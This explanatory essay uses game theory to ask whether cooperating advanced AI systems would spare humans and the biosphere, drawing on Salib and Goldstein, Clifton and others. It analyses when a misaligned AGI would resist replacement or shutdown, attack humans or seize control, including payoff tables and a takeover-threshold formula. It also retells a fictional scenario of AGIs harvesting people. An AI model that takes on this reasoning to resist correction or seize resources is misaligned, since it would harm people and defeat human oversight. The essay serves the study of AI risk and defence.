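# Would cooperating AI systems preserve biological life? The conditions for coexistence between humans and advanced AI

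## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

The coexistence of humans and advanced AI is a topic in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause large-scale harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the early writing was about a single, very powerful machine and what it would do to its makers. A different question is whether humans, and the rest of life on Earth, would survive alongside many such machines that trade, keep their agreements and do not fight one another.

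An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that is at least as capable as humans at most valuable tasks and can pursue long-term goals by itself. A superintelligence is far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly everything. Either is misaligned if its goals differ from the goals its makers, or humanity, want it to have. People sometimes put the question in terms of carbon and silicon intelligence, meaning minds that run on living tissue and on manufactured hardware.

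### Three outcomes

The word "survive" can refer to three different outcomes: the biosphere persists, humans survive as a species, or humans keep control over resources and decisions. The biosphere could persist without humans, since a plague that killed only people would leave most of it alive. Humans could also survive without control, living comfortably for centuries in a world where nothing they decided made any difference.

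*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) defines that last condition, disempowerment, as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This can happen to people without anyone attacking them. Economies and states now depend on human work and thought, which gives people some influence over them. That influence could weaken as AI systems take over the work. According to the forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, if AI development stays on its current path and soon produces AGI, a likely result is that humans survive on fairly modest resources but permanently lose control.

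*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AGI systems keep cooperating with each other but do not preserve biological life. The systems announce that they are the new government. A minority of people accept this, the rest do not, and a major war breaks out between the two human camps. The survivors lead pleasant lives under machine rule, so at this point only human control has failed. The two systems then quietly build a fleet of robots and an economy that does not need people, and they begin harvesting the biosphere, including humans, for building material and fuel. All three outcomes have now failed, while the partnership between the machines is intact. Because the story is fiction, it shows that this combination of cooperation and failure is coherent but gives no reason to think it likely.

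Coordination among AI systems could also reduce one of the risks to people. One reason people might die, according to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is a massive industrial race between AI systems that cannot coordinate. In such a race, any system that kept humans alive would give up a substantial fraction of its resources.

### Why indifference could be dangerous

The worry in this debate is about AI systems that are indifferent to living things, and it does not require them to hate life. It rests on two claims, one about goals and one about resources.

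In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) held that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He named this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be highly skilled in this sense and use that skill to count grains of sand or calculate the decimals of pi. Under this definition, someone who believes in moral facts that any fully rational being would obey can still accept the thesis, because a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts.

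The thesis is about what is possible and leaves open which goals real systems will have. Experience with reward-based training gives some cause for unease, because rewards convey a goal only indirectly and many different goals fit the same rewards. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe a well-known case in which engineers rewarded an AI system for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game, hoping that it would learn to finish the race. Instead, it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly.

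*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. One of these is to acquire resources, since nearly all goals are easier to reach with more of them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses a chess-playing robot as an example. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so if it is capable enough, it has reason to prevent that. It also has reason to gather space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with chess as they do with almost everything.

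Bostrom developed the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis in the 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Certain subgoals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a goal as small as making 32 paperclips might not stop gathering resources once it had made them. It could use more energy to check the count repeatedly, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued more.

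Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this into a small mathematical model. The universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's total utility (the score it tries to maximise) is the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if its utility for that region is the same whatever happens there. Suppose the agent can extract new resources from such a region by steps that recover the resources they use, as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. If the extra resources also let the agent score higher in other regions than it ever could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region it is indifferent to.

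An agent that cares somewhat about the region still interferes if the region's resources are worth enough to it elsewhere. Suppose the state of the region can shift the agent's score by at most 5 points. If the resources are worth 8 points elsewhere, the agent interferes. If they are worth 3, the theorem no longer applies. In the model, an agent takes Earth's resources if they would add more to its score than taking them would subtract. An agent that can take energy from both Earth and space does not need to choose between them, so the much larger supply in space does not support the common reassurance that an AI system would ignore Earth.

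Benson-Tilsen and Soares openly acknowledge several assumptions that limit their model. Their agent is a perfect maximiser that in effect knows the laws of physics, and rival agents appear only as part of an environment it can already predict. The agent also trades as long as trade yields more than force.

Philosophers have also questioned how much follows from the general claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences and finds that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. Showing that more resources would be useful to an agent does seem to fall far short of showing that it will seize them from everyone else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the thesis but doubts its use for prediction, because we often can't tell which of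 two options brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. How well the thesis predicts an agent's behaviour therefore depends a good deal on what other agents are around.

### One dominant AI or several

Bostrom's examples mostly concern what he calls a singleton, a superintelligence that has no significant rival and can therefore set global policy alone. He conceded that other powerful agents complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understood. In a multipolar world, several AI systems or groups hold power and none can dictate to the rest.

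The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compared these worlds in a 2023 draft, *The Polarity Problem*. If each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, a system that ruled alone would have a 10 per cent chance of being friendly to humans. If a large population of systems shared power, about a tenth of them would advocate for humans. Humans might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that the multipolar world is safer.

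If 20 systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being friendly, the probability that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But if similar training makes all 20 likely to share the same flaws, that probability drops back towards 10 per cent. Having a friendly system as an advocate is also far from enough to make humanity safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves warn that prolonged war between AI systems could make humanity a "civilian casualty".

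Their draft also has a simple model of whether one system becomes dominant or the world stays multipolar. It assumes that the first capable AGI will attack potential rivals as soon as it can. A is the time it needs to prepare and carry out the attack, D is the time a second system needs to prepare a defence, and L is the lag between the two systems' arrivals. The first system becomes dominant if A < L + D. If the attack takes 30 days, the defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready on day 18 and the world stays multipolar. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the first system wins before the second arrives.

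AI systems in a multipolar world would not necessarily compete over humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) notes that several AGIs might collude against humans or compete among themselves, and that humans might try to play them off against each other, but it leaves the analysis of these cases to later work. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player in their model, reasoning that many copies with identical goals and the ability to coordinate would in effect be a single decision-maker. This weakens the hope that cooperation among AI systems will protect people, because the better the systems cooperate, the more they may resemble one dominant AI from the human point of view.

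### Three levels of power

How much any of this threatens humans depends on what the machines could do in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein distinguish three levels of power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. The article's example is GPT-4, a 2023 model that its owner could switch off at once. That example is becoming dated, since the same article reports that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged its model Mythos too good at exploiting security holes to release to the public. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but all-out conflict could also go badly for it. Salib and Goldstein intend the moderate level to cover roughly human-level capability, with large error bars on both sides.

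Arguments about coexistence mostly concern that middle level. When AI systems have little power, humans decide whether to coexist with them. When AI systems have high power, they may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, so it is hard to see what would protect people except the systems' own goals. At the middle level, both sides have something to lose, so incentives can help keep the peace. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses nuclear deterrence to argue that peace is stable when each of two self-preserving parties knows the other can destroy it, but doubtful once one of them can win with near certainty.

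*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that humans have leverage over AI because it depends on what they supply and because they can impose losses on it if bargaining fails. The paper assumes that this leverage becomes insufficient as AI capability grows. If so, the middle level is temporary, and an arrangement that works there may not last. Cooperation among AI systems could shorten this stage, because humans who could resist each of ten systems alone might be unable to resist all ten together.

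Some writers think incentives still matter at higher levels of AI capability. Salib and Goldstein suggest that comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory, could keep humans valuable to AI systems long after those systems surpass them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers machines that are too strong for anyone to punish but must still compete for what humans produce. People can flee the machines that take the most, which gives each machine a reason to take less. This is an argument that humans would survive, but it offers little reassurance about human control.

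### How to read a payoff table

Most of the arguments about coexistence use a little game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The example of a shared kitchen is enough to explain the parts they use.

Anna and Ben share a flat. Each week, each of them either does half the cleaning or skips it. Each half that gets done gives both flatmates 2 points of comfort and requires 3 points of effort from the person who does it. If both clean, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only Anna cleans, she gets 2 − 3 = −1 and Ben gets 2. If neither cleans, both get 0. In the table, Anna chooses the row and Ben the column, and each cell lists Anna's payoff before Ben's.

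| | Ben cleans | Ben skips |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cleans | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Anna skips | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

To find Anna's best choice, we can hold Ben's fixed. If Ben cleans, skipping gives her 2 instead of 1. If Ben skips, skipping gives her 0 instead of −1. Skipping is therefore her dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever Ben does. The same holds for Ben. Both skipping is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Both players would prefer that both clean, but from there each gains by skipping. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. In such games, defection is the action by which a player gains at the other's expense, which here is skipping.

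A small change in the payoffs can produce a different game. Suppose that anyone who skips while the other cleans faces a week of reproaches, which lowers their payoff by 1.5 points. Skipping while the other cleans now yields only 0.5, less than the 1 from cleaning. Each does best by cleaning if the other cleans and by skipping if the other skips. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, and it has two Nash equilibria, one in which both clean and one in which both skip. If Anna is confident that Ben will clean, she is no longer tempted to skip.

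Cooperation can also depend on how much the players value future payoffs. Suppose, with the payoffs in the original table, that Ben will clean every week until Anna first skips, and never again after that. Whether this keeps Anna cleaning depends on her discount factor d, the weight between 0 and 1 that she gives to next week's payoff relative to this week's. Cleaning forever is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). Skipping brings 2 points now and nothing afterwards, so cleaning is better if d is above one half. At d = 0.9, cleaning is worth 10 points, and at d = 0.3 only about 1.4. Impatience lowers d, and so does any chance that the arrangement will end, so Ben's threat does little to deter Anna from skipping if she expects to move out soon.

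### The proposed mechanisms

Salib and Goldstein argue that, under today's law, humans and misaligned AGIs would probably face a high-stakes prisoner's dilemma. Other arguments describe ways the parties might avoid this dilemma or change its payoffs.

Repeated exchange under contract would give each side future gains that it would lose by attacking. Trade could make even a much less productive partner worth keeping. The parties might divide territory and resources so that each prefers its share to a fight. AI systems with a slight concern for living things might leave Earth its sunlight because they would give up little by doing so. Mutual dependence would make the machines' own upkeep depend on the survival of people or ecosystems. AI systems might also commit to a pact with one another, for instance by letting each other read their code, and the pact might extend to humans.

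## Why defection can pay however intelligent the players are

A highly intelligent AI system might go to war even if it saw that war is wasteful. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best choice for each side, however intelligent the players are. Salib and Goldstein use a simple model to predict such a dilemma between humans and misaligned AGIs.

### The state-of-nature game

The model has two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each chooses to attack or ignore the other. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, that includes shutting down or retraining an AI system. For AI systems, it ranges from disempowering people to killing them, so the model does not separate the loss of human control from extinction. It also leaves out the rest of the biosphere. A side that ignores the other just pursues its own goals. Salib and Goldstein call this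 game the state of nature, because AI systems in it have neither legal rights nor legal duties. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, so it is the AIs' dominant strategy, and since the table is symmetrical, it is the humans' dominant strategy too. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual attack, which gives each side 1,000, even though each would get 3,000 if both ignored each other.

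Better knowledge of the other side's intentions would not prevent an attack. Suppose the AIs think humans will attack with probability q. Attacking has an expected value of 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q) for them, and ignoring has an expected value of 3,000(1 − q). The difference is 2,000 − 1,000q, which is positive for every q from 0 to 1, so the AIs would attack even if they knew exactly what humans planned to do.

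This proof depends on the payoffs and on each player preferring a higher payoff to a lower one, not on how intelligent the players are. Two unintelligent players might miss the dominant strategy and make peace by mistake, getting 3,000 each, while two highly intelligent players would find it every time and get 1,000 each. The result holds for any payoffs ranked in the same order. The proof also assumes that neither player's choice affects the other's, which some theorists dispute for agents that reason alike or can read each other's code.

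### The case for these payoffs

Salib and Goldstein begin their argument for the payoffs with the fact that an AI system is legally the property of the company that made it, which may copy, modify or delete it at will. They expect companies to use this power even against misaligned systems that do no damage, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent, and running the first takes up computers that could run the second. The system can't pursue its own goals in its spare time or pay for its own computing, because the company owns all of its time and everything it earns.

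A capable AI system would foresee its replacement, which would normally stop it from pursuing its goals. If it resisted, governments would almost certainly back the owner, so it would have a reason to treat people in general as opponents. It would also have a reason to make its attack decisive, because a system that killed one chief executive to prevent a shutdown would then face everyone else. Threats of legal punishment would do little to deter a system that already expects deletion, because it has little left to lose.

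The model also assumes that a successful attacker takes the resources the other side would have used, so a lone attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. It assumes that fighting is destructive, so the two sides' combined payoff falls from 6,000 at peace to 5,000 after a one-sided attack and 2,000 after a mutual one. Finally, it assumes that offence has the advantage, so a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

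These assumptions are reasonable for two rival armies, but less obviously so for a company and its software. In this model, a human "attack" may be routine maintenance, whereas an attack by AI systems is a war against humanity. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that humans' larger initial resources might call for uneven payoffs and that other games could describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

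### Which changes end the dilemma

The payoff from attacking might be lower than in this model. Salib and Goldstein also try a version in which a lone attacker gets only 3,999. The dilemma remains, because 3,999 is still more than the 3,000 each side gets from peace. It ends only if a lone attack is worth less than peace to both sides. If a lone attack is worth 2,900 to each, the result is an assurance game, in which peace is possible but fragile, because either side does better to attack if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is above 1 in 11. If a lone attack is worth only 2,000, that threshold rises to one half.

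A high risk of failure has a similar effect. The 5,000 payoff already allows for some risk of a counterattack, but suppose instead that an attacker gets 5,000 if it wins and nothing if it fails. A lone attack is then better than peace only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. Salib and Goldstein note that even an emergency off switch that worked only some of the time would make attacking humans less worthwhile. A system that could cripple the production of advanced chips would do the same, and the loss of chips would probably hurt AI systems more than people.

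But deterring only the AI systems does not prevent conflict in this game. Suppose an unreliable off switch cuts the value of a lone attack to 2,500 for the AIs but leaves it at 5,000 for humans. Humans still do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do. The AIs can work this out, and against an attacker they get 1,000 by fighting and 0 by holding back, so both sides attack, as before.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, by Denis Saklakov, puts more weight on the AI's incentives. In his model, an AGI earns a reward r at each time step, and at each step humans shut it down with probability p. It can instead take over at a one-time cost C. A takeover always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown. With a discount factor d, a takeover pays if

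C < dr/(1 − d) − r/(1 − d(1 − p)).

The first term is the value of the rewards after a takeover, and the second is the value of staying under human control. If d is 0.99 and p is 0.01, these are 99r and about 50r, so the AGI attacks if its losses from fighting would be less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. If humans are ten times less likely to shut it down, the threshold falls to about 8 steps. If d is 0.9 and p is 0.01, the AGI wouldn't attack even if it expected no losses from fighting, because it would miss one step's reward during the takeover. Patience helped to sustain cooperation in the shared kitchen, but here it favours attack because a takeover secures the AGI's rewards for the whole future.

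The assumption that takeovers always succeed matters a great deal. If a failed attempt meant shutdown, the AGI in the first example would need a success rate of about 51 per cent to justify an attempt, even if there were no other downside.

Saklakov concludes that peace can be an equilibrium if the AGI would lose by attacking, because humans would then feel no need to disable it. This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's account, in which owners replace misaligned systems for profit as well as for safety. On this point their account seems closer to how companies behave, since companies regularly retire software that threatens nobody. A harmless but poorly aligned AI system would therefore still risk being replaced by its owner.

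"Humans" and "AIs" are each many players. Treating each group as one follows a convention in the study of war, where models often treat a whole state as a single decision-maker. The human side is probably more dangerous as many players than it would be as one. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI system keeps the benefit, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on other people, so the company might attack when humanity as a whole would be better off holding back.

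Having many separate AI systems could make an attack on humans less likely. Suppose victory over humans would bring ten systems an extra 2,000 between them, or 200 each, and whichever system led the attack would lose 500. No system would gain by leading, so each would rather another did. But if the ten agree to split that loss, each loses 50 and gains 200, so cooperation among the AI systems makes the attack worthwhile.

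Suppose an AI system does not mind being replaced because its successor would serve its goals just as well. It then gets 3,000 instead of 0 when humans attack and it does not resist. Attacking is still dominant for humans, but the AI now does better by letting them replace it, since fighting would give it only 1,000. Humans survive and keep control, much as they do with ordinary software. However, the AI still has a motive to attack, because if humans left it alone, seizing their resources would give it 5,000 rather than 3,000. Indifference to replacement is also unlikely to come about by accident, since owners replace misaligned systems precisely to get systems with different goals.

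*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) models the relationship between humans and AGI as an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It draws on a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to train AI systems to infer what humans want and help them achieve it, instead of giving the systems a fixed target. But the paper concedes that current AI development does not meet the conditions for an assurance game. Even developers can't see what their systems are trying to maximise, and the systems have no reason to believe that humans are promoting their welfare and no mechanism for dealing with humans who defect. The assurance game therefore describes what developers might aim for better than it describes the present situation.

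### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

The same paper objects that a one-turn game is too simple to model humans and AI. Repetition can sustain cooperation, as it did in the shared kitchen, but only if the players always have future cooperation to lose by defecting.

Suppose Anna and Ben, the flatmates with the cleaning problem, know that their lease ends in exactly ten weeks. In week ten they have no future cooperation to protect, so both skip. In week nine, each knows that the other will skip in week ten whatever happens now. The threat "if you skip this week, I'll skip next week" is therefore empty, and both skip again. The same reasoning applies to week eight and every week before it, so the flatmates never clean, and each gets 0 points instead of 10. Game theorists use the term "backward induction" for this kind of reasoning, which starts at the last round and works back to the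 first.

The forum essay *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* describes the same process as a contest between increasingly sophisticated strategies. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A slightly cleverer strategy does the same but defects in the last round. Once that strategy is common, one that defects in the last two rounds does better, and so on.

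With the flatmates' payoffs, two tit-for-tat players get 10 points each over ten weeks. A player who skips only in the last week gets 11 against tit for tat, so this cleverer strategy spreads. Once everyone uses it, everyone gets 9. A player who skips in the last two weeks then gets 10 while the others get 9, but once everyone does the same, everyone gets 8. Each new strategy benefits the first player to adopt it but lowers everyone's score once it spreads.

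The essay points out that the reasoning can start from a firm upper limit on when the last round will happen, so the players don't need to know the exact date. An agreement between humans and AI systems could have such a limit if both sides were certain that the AI systems would have no use for people after some date. Salib and Goldstein accept this problem, and their case for peace through trade under legal rights for AI requires that the exchanges have no predetermined end.

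Backward induction applies only if the single-round game is itself a prisoner's dilemma. In the version of the cleaning game with reproaches, both flatmates can clean in the last week, so the last week gives them no reason to stop cleaning earlier. Each player must also be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. If Anna thinks Ben might be a simple tit-for-tat player, cleaning in the early weeks can be worth the risk.

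Real people often don't reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction predicts. These results are only mildly reassuring about machines, because AI systems that reason more reliably than people, and know this about each other, would be closer to the ideal players for whom the argument works.

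### What intelligence can change

Intelligence cannot make a dominated action the better choice, but it can change which game the players are in. The most worrying possibility is that it makes war easy to win. According to Salib and Goldstein, an AI system could disregard the losses from war only if it could win with almost no risk, with few losses, and too quickly for humans to destroy the resources it wanted. They think such a system would have to be extremely powerful. But progress towards that point makes an attack more attractive, because it raises the payoff of attacking alone and reduces the damage when both sides attack.

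Other effects of intelligence could favour peace. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why intelligent, rational agents would ever fight when some other outcome would be better for all of them. Apart from a few implausible cases, he finds three explanations. The agents may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, be unable to commit to peace, or fail to coordinate on an available peaceful outcome.

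Private information can make it rational to gamble on war. Suppose a settlement is worth 50 to an AI system, and it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its opponent is weak. War is worth 90 to it if the opponent is weak and 10 if the opponent is strong. Its expected payoff from war is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74, so it fights. One time in five, the opponent will be strong and the system will get 10 instead of 50, even though its reasoning was sound. To avoid the war, it needs better information about its opponent.

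The best argument that smarter agents will cooperate more is that they could overcome these obstacles. Clifton notes that AGIs could let other AGIs inspect copies of them to see what commitments they have made. Two AGIs could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. In the state-of-nature game, if each side could bind itself to ignore the other on condition that the other did the same, both could get 3,000. Such a promise would add a move that the original table leaves out, so the dominance argument would still be correct about the original game but would not apply to the new one.

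Clifton accepts that AGIs may be much better than humans at such things but denies that this guarantees peace. AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. A system that stopped to make itself transparent could fall dangerously behind its rivals. The factors that determine whether a very complex system would fight might also be too complicated for anyone to verify.

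The power to make binding commitments also has dangers. If two systems each commit to punishing any settlement that gives them less than 60 per cent of a disputed resource, no division can satisfy both. Each commitment may have been sensible given what the system knew about the other, but keeping both leads to war. More credible commitments can also encourage threats. Clifton thinks small improvements in the ability to commit could therefore make conflict worse, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would remove some of its causes.

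Developers may train AI systems to work well together, but training could also make them spiteful. Clifton points out that selecting the systems that score best relative to their opponents can reward spite, since harming a rival improves a system's rank even if its own score falls. A highly intelligent system with such preferences would be better at causing harm, and war would be less bad by its own standards.

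Clifton's argument seems stronger while AI systems are still gaining these abilities. The optimists have a better case for the long run, if the systems survive that long without a disastrous conflict. But the methods the optimists rely on would work better between AI systems than between AI systems and people, because a human government can't hand over a copy of itself for inspection or build a successor that is certain to keep its promises. Greater intelligence could therefore bring lasting peace among AI systems while leaving much the same problem of trust between them and humans.

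## Repeated exchange under contract as a reason for peace

People who don't trust each other's promises often cooperate anyway, because they expect to meet again and can punish bad behaviour later. The same reasoning seems to give both sides a reason to keep the peace in the state-of-nature game, where each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks, 1,000 if both attack and 5,000 if it attacks alone.

Suppose humans and AIs play that game over and over. Each side leaves the other alone until the first attack and then attacks in every later round. A side that breaks the peace gains 5,000 − 3,000 = 2,000 at once but loses 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 in each round after that. Keeping the peace is at least as good if the discount factor d is at least

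(5,000 − 3,000)/(5,000 − 1,000) = 0.5.

This is a standard result for repeated games. Any player that values the next round at least half as much as the present one would keep the peace, which is an easy threshold to meet.

The result assumes that the victim of an attack can hit back. In this game an attack is an attempt to stop the other side for good, so a successful attack prevents retaliation. If the winner collects 5,000 in every later round, when peace would have brought it 3,000, attacking is better at any discount factor, and patience makes it more attractive. The threat of retaliation still deters smaller offences, such as theft or fraud, which leave the victim able to respond. Salib and Goldstein try to use this by giving humans and AI systems many small dealings to protect.

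### Why a ban on harming AI systems may not be enough

They first consider a simpler reform, a law that would forbid people to delete an AI system, switch it off permanently or change its goals without its consent. Its owner could still make it work for human purposes all the time. In their model of this reform, humans choose whether to exploit AIs or ignore them, and AIs choose whether to attack or obey. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

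| | AIs attack | AIs obey |
|---|---|---|
| Humans exploit | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In the state of nature, AIs that held back while humans attacked got 0, and humans got 5,000. The new law in effect transfers 1,500 from humans to AIs. Exploited AIs now get 1,500 if they obey and 1,000 if they attack, so they do better by obeying. Humans do better by exploiting obedient AIs than by ignoring them. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, humans exploit and AIs obey, which leaves humans alive and in control.

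This peace would give way to war if humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, because the AIs would then get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying.

The arrangement also depends on the exact payoffs. The AIs will fight unless the transfer exceeds 1,000, and humans will stop exploiting unless it leaves them with more than 3,000. When a lone attack is worth 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. If it is worth 3,999, no transfer does, because any transfer above 1,000 leaves humans with less than 2,999.

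Salib and Goldstein correctly conclude that in such cases the reform cannot produce a safe equilibrium, though it could still reduce the risk. With a transfer of 1,500 in the 3,999 version, the only equilibrium is one in which both sides act unpredictably. The AIs then attack about a third of the time rather than always, which is still far from safe.

A more basic problem is that humans lose whatever the AIs gain. The more generous the protection, the more humans would gain by withdrawing it, and the less reason AIs have to believe it will last. If the AIs expect humans to withdraw it eventually, both sides are back in the state of nature. The problem gets worse if AI systems are becoming more powerful, because humans may then prefer to fight while they can still win. Scholars of war call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of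 the growing power of Athens.

### Small trades that a court can enforce

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a buyer and a seller who each start with something worth 1 to them. If they trade, each ends up with 3. But if the buyer takes the goods and doesn't pay, she gets 5 and the seller gets 0. The seller is equally tempted to take the money and keep the goods. Without contracts, this is another prisoner's dilemma, so the trade doesn't happen.

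A court can change these payoffs by making whoever breaks the contract pay compensation and legal costs. Cheating then yields only 2, and both sides do best by keeping the deal.

No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to attack each other, because a successful attack would destroy the court and perhaps everyone who could sue. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for some computing time, followed by more contracts of the same kind. Each side would then get what it wants gradually instead of trying to seize everything at once.

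Current law makes even these small deals very difficult, because an AI system is its owner's property and can't make an enforceable contract. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, which are lawsuits for harm done to them or their property. Corporations already have these rights.

The contracts would be worth little without the other two rights. If people could destroy an AI system without penalty, their offers to it would be more like threats. If they could take its property, it would have no reason to earn any. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of Jewish merchants. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese, since they couldn't recover their loans once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

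Salib and Goldstein then combine the trading game with the possibility of war. Each completed trade gives both sides 3 points, and they can then trade again. At any point, either side can attack instead, which ends the game and gives a lone attacker 5,000 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have got by attacking at the start. They stress that the numbers only illustrate the idea that many small gains can add up to more than one large seizure.

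They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This is decent evidence about people, though the review also implies a good number of contrary results, and heavy trade among the European powers did not prevent war in 1914. None of the evidence involves a trading partner that might soon be able to do all the other side's work itself.

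### How patient the traders would have to be

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and remark that including it would generally just mean that cooperation needed more rounds to be worth more than attacking. But for many discount factors, no number of rounds is enough. With a discount factor of d, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − d), by the same sum as in the shared kitchen. At d = 0.999 that is 3,000, which is less than the value of a single attack.

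For trade to be worth more than 5,000, d must exceed 0.9994. This condition is stricter when the parties trade less often. If they trade every day, a daily d of 0.9994 compounds to about 0.80 per year, so a player could value next year's gains about 20 per cent less than this year's and still prefer peace. If they trade once a year, the player could value next year's gains only 0.06 per cent less.

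As a rough rule, peace is better for AI systems than attack only if a year's gains from trade, as a share of the gains from an attack, exceed the yearly discount rate. Daily trades worth 3 add up to 1,095 a year, or about 22 per cent of the 5,000 an attack would bring. The case for peace is therefore fairly good if trade with humans provides a large part of what AI systems want, and poor if it provides little. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, which would help, but the AI side's gains from them might still be small compared with the value of everything humans own.

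Economic growth makes peace more valuable if the gains from trade increase every year, but it also gives an attacker more to seize. The model keeps the value of an attack at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, which makes peace look safer than it would be if the winner could take the loser's savings.

An AI system with long-term goals might care about the distant future as much as the present, but it would still have to discount future trade for the chance that trade will stop. Suppose a perfectly patient system trades daily and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance each year that humans will repeal its rights, leaving it with nothing. Its effective yearly discount factor is 0.75, below the 0.80 it would need to keep the peace, so it attacks. The stability of the law could therefore matter more than the patience of the AI.

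The model also, oddly, sets a lone attacker's total to 5,000 regardless of what it earned before, so a player that had made 6,000 from 2,000 trades would lose 1,000 by attacking. War might well destroy some past gains, but an AI system that wants to discover prime numbers, one of Salib and Goldstein's own examples, would presumably keep the primes it had already found.

This matters most in the worked example with three rounds, where a trade is worth 4 to each side, a lone attack 10 and mutual attack 2. Three trades bring 12, more than the 10 from a lone attack, so neither side gains by attacking a partner that keeps trading, even in the last round. If an attacker could keep its earlier earnings, attacking that partner in the last round would bring 4 + 4 + 10 = 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round, and backward induction would lead them to attack in the first. The endless version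 avoids this problem if the players are patient enough, because the threshold of 0.9994 comes from comparing an attack now with all the trade still to come.

### How confident each side would have to be

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains a second equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game has become an assurance game.

They don't calculate how much confidence a player would need, but it follows from their payoffs. Let V be the value of lasting trade to each side, and let p be the chance that the other side will trade rather than attack. Trading is worth pV, since a player that trades with an attacker gets nothing. Attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is therefore better if

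p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Value of lasting trade (V) | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 20% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

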